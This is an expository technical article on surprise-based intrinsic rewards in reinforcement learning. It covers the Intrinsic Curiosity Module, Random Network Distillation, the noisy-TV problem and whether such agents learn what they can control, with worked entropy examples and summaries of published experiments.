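# Surprise-based intrinsic rewards and the learning of controllable features

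## What surprise rewards are, and what counts as controllable

A surprise-based intrinsic reward is a number that a reinforcement-learning agent computes from its own predictions. Some designs reward the agent for observing something it failed to predict, while others reward it when nothing unexpected happens. Researchers use these rewards to train agents on tasks that give little or no feedback. Many also hope that the agent will learn which parts of its environment it can affect. This is difficult because surprise measures what an agent cannot predict, which is different from what it can control.

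The idea dates from the early 1990s. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller whenever reality failed to match its world model's predictions. He dates the first implementation to 1990 in a later retrospective (Schmidhuber, 2010). In a second 1991 paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, he identified the problem that in a partly random environment the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable, and he proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead.

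### Agents, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making sequences of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop in which an agent uses a rule called its policy to choose an action based on its internal state. The environment then returns an observation, which the agent uses to update its internal state before acting again. The environment has its own state, which the observation may reveal fully or only partly. For example, a robot's camera image doesn't show what is behind a closed door, though that is part of the building's state.

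The agent also receives a reward at each step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. An extrinsic reward comes from the task, such as points in a game or +1 for reaching an exit. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes it as a fixed function that an expert supplies and that does not depend on the agent's past experience. An intrinsic reward does depend on that experience, so the same corridor can yield a large reward on the first visit and none on the hundredth. Under the definition the paper adopts, a reward is intrinsic if it compares pieces of information without regard to their meaning. The paper classes hunger as an extrinsic motivation, even though it comes from inside the body, because the reason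 for acting lies in the food.

Researchers turned to intrinsic rewards because many tasks give reward only rarely. A learning algorithm improves a policy by favouring actions that led to more reward over actions that led to less, so it has no basis for improvement if every attempt gets zero. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested such a case in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. The agent can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it gets +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents that learned from this reward alone did not find the goal in any trial. Agents that also received an intrinsic reward for prediction error typically ended up reaching it every time.

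The usual way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write as

r = rᵉ + β rⁱ

where rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ the intrinsic one, and β the weight on the intrinsic part. The weight can be small. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues multiplied the intrinsic reward by 0.01, without tuning, and scores improved in four of the five. An experimenter can also drop the extrinsic reward altogether, and this is the cleaner way to find out what surprise teaches by itself, since no task reward is there to take the credit.

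### Surprise and entropy

The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability the agent's model assigned to o before it occurred. With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats. An event with probability 1/8 under the model has a surprise of −ln(1/8) = ln 8, or about 2.08 nats. An event with probability 1 has no surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Because surprise is a logarithm, the surprises of independent events add. Two such events with probability 1/8 each have a joint probability of 1/64 and a total surprise of about 4.16 nats.

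Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

H = −Σ p(o) log p(o)

It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely.

How surprising an observation is depends a good deal on what information the model uses. Burda and colleagues use a forward model, which takes the current observation and the agent's action and predicts features of the next observation. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) uses a density model, which ignores the action and estimates how likely an observation is given those already seen in the same episode. The two models can give very different results for the same observation. For example, when an agent that knows a building well enters a room for the first time in an episode, surprise is very low under the forward model, which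 can predict the view, but high under the density model, because the episode has included no similar view.

Many implementations don't compute a probability. Burda and colleagues, for example, use the squared distance between the predicted and observed features. This matches surprise, up to scale and an added constant, if the model's prediction is a Gaussian distribution of fixed width. Terminology also varies. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call −log p "surprisal" and use "surprise" for the gap between the true and learned probabilities.

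### The four-room house

In this thought experiment, a house has four rooms. Three are quiet, each with a single fixed view, and no two rooms look alike. The fourth has a screen that shows one of 97 pictures at each step, chosen independently and with equal probability. A switch in that room turns the screen off, making the room as quiet as the others. Fickinger and colleagues tested agents in grid worlds much like this house, with dark rooms, rooms full of lights that change colour at random, and switches that stop the changes.

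Once an agent has learned all there is to learn about the house, its model predicts the next view in the quiet rooms with probability 1, so its surprise there is zero. In front of the screen, even the best possible model gives each picture probability 1/97, so the surprise at every picture stays at ln 97, or about 4.57 nats, however long the agent watches.

Uncertainty of this sort, which more data cannot remove, is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's own ignorance, and more data can remove it; an agent new to the house does not know what lies behind each door, and a few visits put that right. Surprise mixes the two. If q is the true distribution of observations and p the model's, then on average

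surprise = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from that distribution. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. Suppose an agent has watched the screen only briefly, and its model puts probability 1/2 on one picture and spreads the rest evenly over the other 96. Its average surprise is about 5.21 nats. Further watching removes the 0.64 nats of divergence and leaves the 4.57 nats of entropy.

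The divergence is the quantity that Achiam and Sastry call surprise. An agent cannot compute it directly, since it does not know the true probabilities, and one of the two approximations they derived is to reward −log p itself. In a nearly deterministic environment this substitution costs little. In front of the screen it brings in 4.57 nats per step that have nothing to do with learning. Burda and colleagues make the same point about their own method: with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy of the transition, and the agent will seek out the transitions with the most entropy. (The literature knows this as the noisy-TV problem.)

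The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the learner. Burda and colleagues note that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the environment can cause the same problem even when nothing is truly random. If a fixed computer program chose the pictures, the screen would be deterministic, but an agent that could not work out the program would keep being surprised by the pictures.

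### Why surprise and control come apart

A controllable feature is a part of the environment that the agent's actions can change in a way the agent can learn to predict. In the house, the agent's location and whether the screen is on are both controllable. Which picture the screen shows is not, because the agent can get rid of the pictures but cannot pick one.

For the fully trained agent with a forward model, both controllable features carry zero surprise, because it can predict what each step and each press of the switch will do. The picture carries 4.57 nats. A reward for surprise therefore ends up coming only from the picture, the one feature the agent doesn't control, and it continues indefinitely. Reversing the sign of the reward doesn't fix this, because the agent can get as much reward by staying in a quiet room and never learning that the switch exists as it can by pressing the switch.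 Researchers call this the dark-room problem.

The size of the mismatch is easy to work out. Let the agent stand at the switch with the screen on, and let it press with probability 1/2. To someone who does not know what it did, the next observation has an entropy of 2.98 nats. To someone who knows the action, the average is 2.29 nats: zero after a press, 4.57 otherwise. The difference of 0.69 nats, or ln 2, is the mutual information between action and observation, and it corresponds exactly to the one yes-or-no choice that the switch offers. With a perfect forward model, a surprise reward pays the 2.29 and leaves out the 0.69. (Empowerment, another family of intrinsic rewards, pays for the 0.69.)

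All of this describes an agent that has finished learning, but the best argument for surprise rewards concerns the time before that. An agent that has never pressed the switch cannot predict that the screen will go blank, so pressing it is surprising. The agent receives a reward, and its forward model learns what the switch does. On this view, the epistemic part of surprise temporarily rewards the agent for trying things, some of which it will be able to control. The argument is sound, but it leaves open whether this temporary reward is large enough to matter next to the 4.57 nats per step from the screen, and whether the agent still has any use for the switch once pressing it is no longer rewarded.

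### Two meanings of learning what is controllable

The claim that an agent "learns controllable features" has two meanings, which discussions of surprise rewards often conflate. It can be about representation, meaning that the agent's internal features encode what its actions affect. In the house, they would encode whether the screen is on but not which picture is showing. The claim can also be about behaviour, meaning that the agent uses its control, for instance by going to the switch and pressing it when the screen is on.

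Either can hold without the other. An agent rewarded for surprise might encode the switch well but never press it, because pressing it would turn off the screen and end the reward. Conversely, an agent might learn a fixed routine of turning left on entering the fourth room and pressing whatever is there. This turns the screen off without any internal feature that links the switch to the screen, and the routine will fail if someone moves the switch to the opposite wall.

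Evidence for the claim about representation has to come from the features. The standard method is to freeze the agent's network and train a small decoder, called a probe, to predict some fact from its features. Success at decoding whether the screen is on proves little by itself, since almost any summary of the image will preserve that fact. It would be more informative if the screen's status were easy to decode and the identity of the picture hard, and if an untrained network showed no such difference. A sharper test would put two identical lamps in a room, one that the agent operates and one that goes on and off by itself equally often. If the features track control, the state of the agent's lamp should be easier to decode.

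Claims about representation often rest on intuition rather than measurement. Burda and colleagues discuss inverse-dynamics features, which a network learns by predicting which action led from one observation to the next. They write that such features should correspond to whatever is under the agent's "immediate control", and they present this as the intuition behind the method. The intuition is reasonable, since a feature that no action affects is of little help in guessing the action, but someone still has to measure whether the learned features behave this way.

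Behaviour is easier to check than features. One can count how often the agent presses the switch, compare the count with that of an agent acting at random, and see whether the presses come when the screen is on. Moving the switch then shows whether the agent has learned something more flexible than a fixed routine. Fickinger and colleagues counted presses in a grid world where a switch stops the flashing lights. Agents trained with Random Network Distillation, which rewards prediction error, never learned to press it. Agents trained to minimise surprise did, as did agents trained with the authors' own method, which sets a surprise-seeking policy against a surprise-avoiding one. The counts are direct evidence about behaviour, but they probably make the results look better than they were, because the authors ran each method with six random seeds and compared only the best three. They don't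 show what features the agent learned, because an agent rewarded for low surprise can learn to press a switch that quiets the screen whatever its network encodes.

Much of the experimental literature reports other results, such as game scores or the number of rooms an agent visits, neither of which is a direct measure of control. An agent can visit all four rooms of the house without touching the switch. Burda and colleagues also caution that game score is only a proxy for exploration, since a game's rewards need not match what a curious agent does.

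## Rewarding prediction error in features that reflect the agent's actions

An agent rewarded for failing to predict its next camera image will keep collecting reward from whatever in the image is hard to predict, whether or not its actions affect it. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Their agent learns features that help to work out which action it took, and its reward is its error in predicting those features instead of the image.

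"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" divides everything that can change an observation into three groups: things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle driven by someone else), and things it doesn't control and that don't affect it (such as leaves moving in a breeze). The paper argues that good features should represent the first two groups and not respond to the third.

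### How the module computes its reward

At each step, the module uses the observation before the action, sₜ, the action, aₜ, and the observation after it, sₜ₊₁. A neural network φ, called the encoder, turns the two observations into feature vectors φₜ and φₜ₊₁. In the 2017 experiments, each observation was a stack of four greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, which the encoder reduced to 288 numbers.

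An inverse model takes both feature vectors and assigns a probability to each action the agent could have taken. Its loss is the surprise of the action the agent did take:

L_I = −log p(aₜ | φₜ, φₜ₊₁)

A forward model takes φₜ and the action and produces a prediction φ̂ₜ₊₁ of the next feature vector. Its loss is half the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

L_F = ½ ‖φ̂ₜ₊₁ − φₜ₊₁‖²

The intrinsic reward is the same error with a scaling factor η:

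rⁱ = (η/2) ‖φ̂ₜ₊₁ − φₜ₊₁‖²

A standard algorithm then trains the policy on the sum of this reward and any task reward. The whole system minimises

−λ E[Σ rₜ] + (1 − β) L_I + β L_F

where Pathak and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and β to 0.2. (This β divides the weight between the two models. It is not the weight on the intrinsic reward that the same letter usually denotes.) The forward model and the policy pull in opposite directions, since training makes the model's error smaller and steers the policy towards places where the error is still large.

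*Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) builds on ICM by training the module's encoder only on the inverse loss. If the forward loss also trained the encoder, the encoder could reduce that loss by mapping all observations to nearly the same vector, which would be easy to predict and would teach the agent nothing. The paper also gives the policy a separate encoder, so the module's features serve only to compute the reward. Even if those features captured exactly what the agent controls, the policy's features might not.

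### What predicting actions keeps and discards

The four-room house shows why the method should work. Suppose the agent stands at the switch with the screen on and presses with probability 1/2. If the features contain nothing about the screen, the inverse model can only guess whether the agent pressed, and its loss averages ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the features record whether the screen is on, the loss falls to zero, because the screen goes blank only after a press. Also recording which of the 97 pictures is showing can't lower the loss any further. Training therefore favours features for the screen's status but not for the picture. Without the picture in the features, the forward model soon makes no errors, so the agent stops receiving the intrinsic reward of 4.57 nats per step that the screen would otherwise provide indefinitely.

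However, the inverse loss doesn't remove the picture from the features. An encoder with random starting weights already preserves much of the information in the image, and the loss doesn't penalize information that it doesn't use. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) uses the term "underfiltering" for this problem, in which noise that remains in the features keeps both the forward error and the reward high.

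The loss can also lead the encoder to represent things outside the agent's control. If the agent jumps whenever an enemy comes close, the enemy's position helps the inverse model predict the action, so the encoder may learn to represent that position. This could be how the features come to include things that affect the agent, since the loss has no term for them. Pathak and colleagues describe the features inconsistently, in one place as covering whatever affects the agent and in another as covering only what its actions influence.

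Delayed effects cause the opposite problem, in which the features leave out something controllable. Suppose the screen goes dark three steps after the press. The observations immediately before and after the press no longer show any effect of it, so the loss stays at 0.69 nats whatever the encoder records about the screen, and the features may omit the screen's status. The agent can still turn the screen off, but its reward may no longer reflect the change. Burda and colleagues mention that inverse-dynamics features may omit important things that the agent cannot affect immediately. "Immediately" means within one agent step, which in the 2017 training consisted of an action repeated four times in Doom and six times in Mario.

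Inverse models can lose controllable information even without a delay. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives the example of six states in a ring, where one action moves the agent forward one state and the other moves it back one. Suppose the encoder gives opposite states the same features, pairing 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6. The features before and after a move still identify the action, so the inverse loss is zero. The forward error can also fall to zero, since moving forward from 1 or 4 always leads to the features shared by 2 and 5. An agent that has moved three states forward from state 1 and three back has seen every transition between these features, so it would get no reward for reaching states 5 and 6 for the first time.

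*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves that one-step inverse models can merge states in this way even in a fully deterministic environment, and that an exploration method based on them can then fail to find a set of policies that together reach every state. One response is to use inverse models that span several steps. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) gives an example in which two states need different actions but can share features without raising the inverse loss. Planning with those features earns half of the best possible return, and training the features to predict reward as well does not fix the problem.

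A different failure arises if the game shows the player's last button press on screen. As *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) points out, the inverse model can then infer the action from that part of the image and ignore the rest, including the agent's own state.

### The Doom and Mario experiments

Pathak and colleagues first tested ICM in VizDoom, a research platform based on the first-person game Doom. The map has nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent gets +1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and an episode ends when it does or after 2,100 steps. They compared ICM with the same learning algorithm without curiosity, and with a version that has no inverse model and computes the forward model's prediction error on pixels.

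When the agent started about 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, the algorithm without curiosity failed and both curious agents learned the task. From about 350 steps away, only ICM succeeded, with a perfect score in 66% of runs. Each method had three runs, so this presumably means two of them. At the shorter distance, ICM averaged 100%, compared with 46.1% for VIME, which rewards information gained about the environment's dynamics. This comparison is loose because the VIME figure came from another paper and a different policy-learning algorithm.

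Pathak and colleagues tested whether ICM filters out things the agent can't affect by replacing 40% of the image with white noise, with the agent starting at the shorter distance. ICM still reached a perfect score, while the pixel version, which had solved the task without noise, did much worse. This is good evidence that the reward can withstand noise unrelated to the agent's actions. But although the noise could obscure the useful part of the reward, it covered the same part of the image wherever the agent went, so it could not attract the agent to any particular place.

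In Super Mario Bros., the agents learned to cross more than 30% of the first level, and to kill or dodge enemies, without any reward from the game. The authors suggest this happened because an agent that dies early keeps seeing the same small part of the game, which it soon learns to predict. The agents got no further than a pit 38% of the way through the level, which takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump.

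They then moved the agent to other levels. After training on Level 1, where it covered a mean distance of 711, it covered 319 on Level 3 without further training but only 32 on Level 2, which is set at night. Another 1.5 million iterations of training with curiosity on Level 2 raised this to 466. Agents trained on Level 2 from scratch reached 400 in the same number of iterations and 456 in 3.5 million. With standard errors of 33 and 38, the difference between 456 and 466 means little, so the earlier training seems to have saved time on the new level without taking the agent further. On Level 3, more training reduced the distance to 98. They explain that the agent reached a point it could not get past, where its prediction error was so small that it received almost no reward, and its policy gradually degenerated.

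All of these results concern behaviour, and the comparison with pixels doesn't show that ICM did better because its features reflect the agent's actions. Features from a trained encoder are also much more compact than raw pixels and contain less irrelevant detail, which could also explain the result.

### Fifty-four environments and four kinds of features

The large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, who included three of ICM's four designers, provided a better comparison. It covered 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robotics tasks, two-player Pong in which both players were curious, and two versions of a maze, one with a television whose channel the agent could change. The agents learned from curiosity alone, except in a few separate tests that added a task reward.

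The authors also removed the signal that an episode has ended. Game designers usually make death a bad outcome, so an agent that can tell when it has died gets a hint about the task. In Breakout, a reward of +1 for each step survived is enough to produce a high score. In this study, death was just another transition, usually back to the start of the game. The agents still mostly avoided dying, because they had seen the start many times and could predict it well.

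The reward was the forward model's error in one of four feature spaces: raw pixels, the output of a network with fixed random weights, features from a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them), and inverse-dynamics features, as in ICM. Each space was judged by whether its features stay fixed during training, are compact, and are sufficient, meaning that they keep everything important.

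| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe |

Pixels did badly in every environment. The autoencoder's features did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features and were less stable in training, so the full Atari comparison included only random and inverse-dynamics features. Agents with inverse-dynamics features collected more game reward than an agent acting at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Over most of the training period, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Inverse-dynamics features did better than random features in 55% of the games.

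That is about 26 games out of 48. A fair coin gives at least 26 heads in 48 tosses about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that inverse-dynamics features are better at all. Replacing those features with the output of an untrained network made little difference, but the agents should have explored much worse without them if they had explored well because their features reflected what they controlled.

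This means that these agents mostly didn't need inverse-dynamics features to do well at Atari. Those features may still encode what an agent controls, since comparing scores can't reveal what they contain. The paper suggests that Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve most of what matters, and that fixed features make the forward model's job easier. It also reports no sign of agents being drawn to randomness in the games, so filtering out uncontrollable noise would probably have helped little.

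The best Mario result also came from random features. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel instead of 128, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. It clearly controlled the character to get that far, although its reward came from features that were not trained to reflect its actions.

Transfer to new Mario levels, however, gives some support to the claim about control. The authors trained agents on Level 1-1 and then on another level, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. Earlier training helped with both random and inverse-dynamics features on Level 1-2, where the colours are similar. On Level 1-3, where the colour scheme changes from day to night, it helped only with inverse-dynamics features. The colour of the sky doesn't help in guessing which button the agent pressed, so an encoder trained to guess actions can learn to ignore it, but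 a random network can't.

Still, the evidence comes from only two pairs of levels in one game, and the authors say the finding needs more analysis across many environments. They also did not test transfer with autoencoder features, so any learned features might have transferred better than random ones, whether or not they related to control.

The forward models of both kinds of agent took the action as an input, so the reward still depended on the agent's actions. The study therefore tests whether the features need to reflect what the agent can control, but not whether the reward needs to depend on its actions at all.

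### Random Network Distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, took the action out of the prediction. Random Network Distillation (RND) uses two networks that each turn an observation x into a vector. The target network, f, has random weights that never change. The predictor, f̂, trains on the observations the agent meets and learns to reproduce the target's output. The reward is the remaining error:

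rⁱ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the reward is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as they become familiar. An experiment on images of handwritten digits showed this effect. A predictor was trained on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and the more examples of that digit it had trained on, the smaller its error was on new ones.

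RND therefore rewards novelty without predicting what happens next. In the four-room house, the agent gets the same reward for seeing the blank screen whether it pressed the switch or somebody else did. It also gets no more reward from the 97 pictures once the predictor has learned them all. The target's output for a given picture is always the same, so it doesn't matter that the next picture is unpredictable.

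The authors compared RND with a version in which the predictor received the current observation and the action and had to predict the random features of the next observation. They kept the rest of the method the same. Both agents also received the game's own rewards. The final mean scores on six Atari games with rare rewards were:

| Game | RND | Forward error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
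| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

RND's lead over forward error is by far the widest in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for forward error kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The experimenters had set the game to repeat the previous action at random, so near the border between the rooms the agent could not know whether its next step would take it across, and its prediction error never went away. The agent was exposed to this noise because it was predicting the consequences of its own actions. However, the forward model in this comparison used random features, so the experiment does not show how ICM would have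 done.

RND agents still learned to use the things they could control. Without any reward from the game, they consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and in one run found 21. Reaching these rooms involves picking up keys and opening doors. The novelty reward peaked when the agent picked up an object, passed a difficult obstacle, narrowly escaped an enemy or lost a life. In a game like this, the player has to do something specific to reach many unfamiliar sights, so a reward for novelty indirectly rewards doing it.

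Once the agents had collected the game rewards they could reliably get, they kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. The authors call this "dancing with skulls" and think it may happen because such dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agents' experience.

RND also did badly when an action's benefit came only much later. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Each key opens one door, and the last room lies behind two doors. To get in, the agent has to save keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them brings an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that RND gave too little incentive to do this, and their agents did so only rarely, by chance.

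### Later uses and changes

ICM and RND are now standard components and baselines. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of fruit-fly behaviour, uses both as comparison models and weights ICM's inverse and forward losses at 0.8 and 0.2, as in the original 2017 work. In *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) keep ICM's basic design but learn how much its reward should count in each state. A small network raises the weight in states where curiosity tends to precede task reward and lowers it elsewhere. They tested the method on five grid-world tasks with five random seeds each, and report faster and steadier learning than with fixed weights on four of them. On the fifth, a large empty room, the method showed no clear advantage because the agent almost never received task reward, which left the network almost nothing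 to learn from.

In *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023) replaced the inverse model with a set of small recurrent modules that compete to represent the current observation and predict the next. Their agent outscored a curiosity agent like the one in the 2018 study on 16 of 18 Atari games. But they treated death as the end of the game, which gave the agent information about the task that the 2018 study had removed, so it is hard to tell how much of the score came from curiosity alone.

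Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026), in *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, compute forward error in an autoencoder's features and add the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the current image. They use the sum to reward the agent and to choose which past experiences it trains on again. They report faster learning on image-based control tasks such as balancing a pole. The method and its reported gains do not depend on features that single out what the agent controls.

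Some recent work changes the reward without specifying which features to use. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) subtracts from the prediction error an estimate of the error that would remain after unlimited training, so the agent earns reward only for error it can still reduce. ICM is the special case in which that estimate is always zero. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a robotics paper, groups Curiosity-Critic with other rewards for learning progress and contrasts them with ICM's use of raw prediction error.

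*Sensorimotor World Models* also trains an encoder with an inverse model, but the encoder's features become part of the world model that the agent later uses. The inverse and forward losses train the encoder together, and the inverse loss prevents it from giving every observation the same features. The method is a more direct attempt than ICM to make an agent represent what its actions affect, because the features are used for more than computing a reward.

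Work on RND has mostly tried to make its measure of novelty more reliable. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that RND's results depend on how the random target is initialised, and that the reward fades as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) uses many random targets instead of one and finds that this matters for reliable exploration. Only *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the bonus depend on the action again. Its targets are random value functions, which depend on the state, the action and what tends to follow, so the bonus can reflect how the environment responds.

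*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies RND outside games, to language models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Small predictor networks learn to match random targets computed from the language model's hidden states, and their remaining error is the novelty bonus. In the paper's experiments, features from several intermediate layers gave a cleaner signal than those from the last layer alone.

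## Why random noise attracts these agents, and the repairs

Most of these methods predict a single value for each feature, and the best single guess about a random outcome is its average. Suppose a light is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability at each step. A forward model trained on enough observations of the light predicts 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25. An agent rewarded for prediction error therefore receives 0.25 per step for as long as it watches the light.

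Rewards for seeing a wide variety of observations can also attract agents to noise, even though they don't involve predicting the next step. Fickinger and colleagues give a formula for how strongly such a reward favours noise.

### How much time the agent spends at the screen

The formula applies to a block MDP, an environment where each hidden state can produce different observations but no two states can produce the same one. The four-room house is an example if each room counts as a state, because the pictures appear only in the fourth room. We assume for now that nobody touches the switch and the screen stays on.

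Let d(s) be the share of time the agent spends in state s, and p(o|s) the probability that this state emits observation o. Because o can come from only one state, its overall probability is d(s) p(o|s), and its surprise splits into two parts:

−log d(o) = −log d(s) − log p(o|s)

Averaging over everything the agent sees gives

H(o) = Σ d(s) H(o|s) + H(s)

The first term is the average entropy of the observations each state emits. The second is the entropy of the distribution of states the agent visits, which is highest when the agent spends equal time in each. Good exploration raises the second term, but an agent that maximises the sum can also raise the first by going where the observations are random.

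To find the best division of time, write hᵢ for the entropy of what state i emits and μᵢ for the share of time spent there. The agent maximises Σ μᵢhᵢ − Σ μᵢ log μᵢ, with the shares adding up to 1. At the maximum, hᵢ − log μᵢ has the same value for every state, so

μᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

In the house, h is 0 for each quiet room and ln 97 for the screen room, so the weights are 1, 1, 1 and 97. The agent therefore spends 97% of its time at the screen and 1% in each quiet room. This split maximizes the entropy of the observations because the agent sees each of the house's 100 different sights equally often.

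Exploring adds very little reward. An agent that never leaves the screen gets 4.57 nats, while one that divides its time in the best possible way gets ln 100, or 4.61. An agent that divides its time equally between the rooms gets only 2.53. A more realistic screen makes the imbalance far worse. A screen of only 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, about 10³⁰, and the house would need that many quiet rooms before the agent spent half its time away from the screen.

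The formula assumes that the agent can divide its time freely among the rooms, without having to walk between them. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to Random Network Distillation (RND), which they model as maximising the entropy of observations. This is a simplification because RND can learn all 97 pictures, and the formula fits it better when there are too many to learn. An agent with a perfect forward model does even worse than the formula predicts. It can predict which room it will enter next, so the H(s) part of its surprise disappears, and it gets the most reward by spending all its time at the screen.

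### Noise the agent watches and noise it triggers

Some noise occurs whatever the agent does, such as random pictures on a screen. Action-dependent noise is set off by the agent's own actions. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) also divides action-independent noise into noise that is the same everywhere, such as static over the whole camera image, and noise that depends on the state, such as an object wandering at random.

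The distinction matters for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, whose inverse-dynamics features can leave out the pictures on a screen that changes by itself, because those pictures don't help to identify the action. But if the agent holds a remote control, the picture stays the same until the agent presses a button, which brings up one of the 97 pictures at random. The change of picture is then the only sign of a press.

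If the agent presses half the time and the features contain nothing about the picture, the inverse model's loss is 0.69 nats. Features that sort the pictures into two equal groups reveal some of the presses and lower the loss to about 0.48. Features that identify every picture lower it to about 0.03, and the remaining loss comes from presses that happen to bring up the same picture again. Training therefore favours features that record which picture is showing. The forward model must then predict the next picture after each press, which it can't do, so the agent can keep collecting reward by pressing the button.

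The agent here controls whether the picture changes, but that change is visible only in the pictures. Features that capture what the agent controls therefore also capture the content of the pictures, which it doesn't control.

Burda and colleagues created this situation by adding a television to their nine-room maze, along with an action that changed its channel at random. The agents received both the curiosity reward and the usual reward for reaching the goal, and the researchers tested both inverse-dynamics and random features. They report that the television slowed learning drastically and plot learning curves with and without it, but they do not quantify the slowdown. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when trained for long enough. The goal reward may have helped them get away from the television, so the result could have been worse with curiosity alone.

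Games can contain such traps without anyone adding them. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes one in Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. Each time the car leaves a maze and re-enters, the banks reappear in random places. Gameplay videos showed an inverse-dynamics agent repeatedly leaving and re-entering while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it couldn't predict either. This also earned it a high score, because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. As the score rose, the car covered much less of the maze.

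Many later tests use a simpler kind of action-dependent noise, in which one action replaces the next observation with a random image. The inverse model can identify that action by detecting that a random image has appeared, so its loss doesn't train the features to encode which image it is. Inverse-dynamics agents still do badly in these tests, probably because training doesn't remove unneeded details from the features.

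RND is also vulnerable when there are many images to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an action that displayed photographs from a standard image collection. Both RND and inverse-dynamics agents did much worse with this action than without it.

### Subtracting the expected noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed aleatoric mapping agents, which estimate how much of the prediction error is due to noise and subtract it. The method starts from the standard split of expected squared error into noise, bias (the model's systematic error) and variance (how much the model's predictions depend on the data it happened to see). A curious agent should look for variance, because more data reduces it, but the agent can observe only the total error.

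Their network makes two predictions about each part j of the next observation: its value, ŝⱼ, and the variance of the noise, σ̂ⱼ². The reward, averaged over all D parts, is

rⁱ = (1/D) Σⱼ [(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² − η σ̂ⱼ²]

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. For each part, the training loss is

(sⱼ − ŝⱼ)² / (2σ̂ⱼ²) + (λ/2) log σ̂ⱼ²

The first term penalises errors less where the network predicts high noise, and the second stops it from predicting high noise everywhere. With λ = 1, the loss is smallest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. For the random light, σ̂² therefore settles at 0.25, and with η = 1 the average reward falls to zero.

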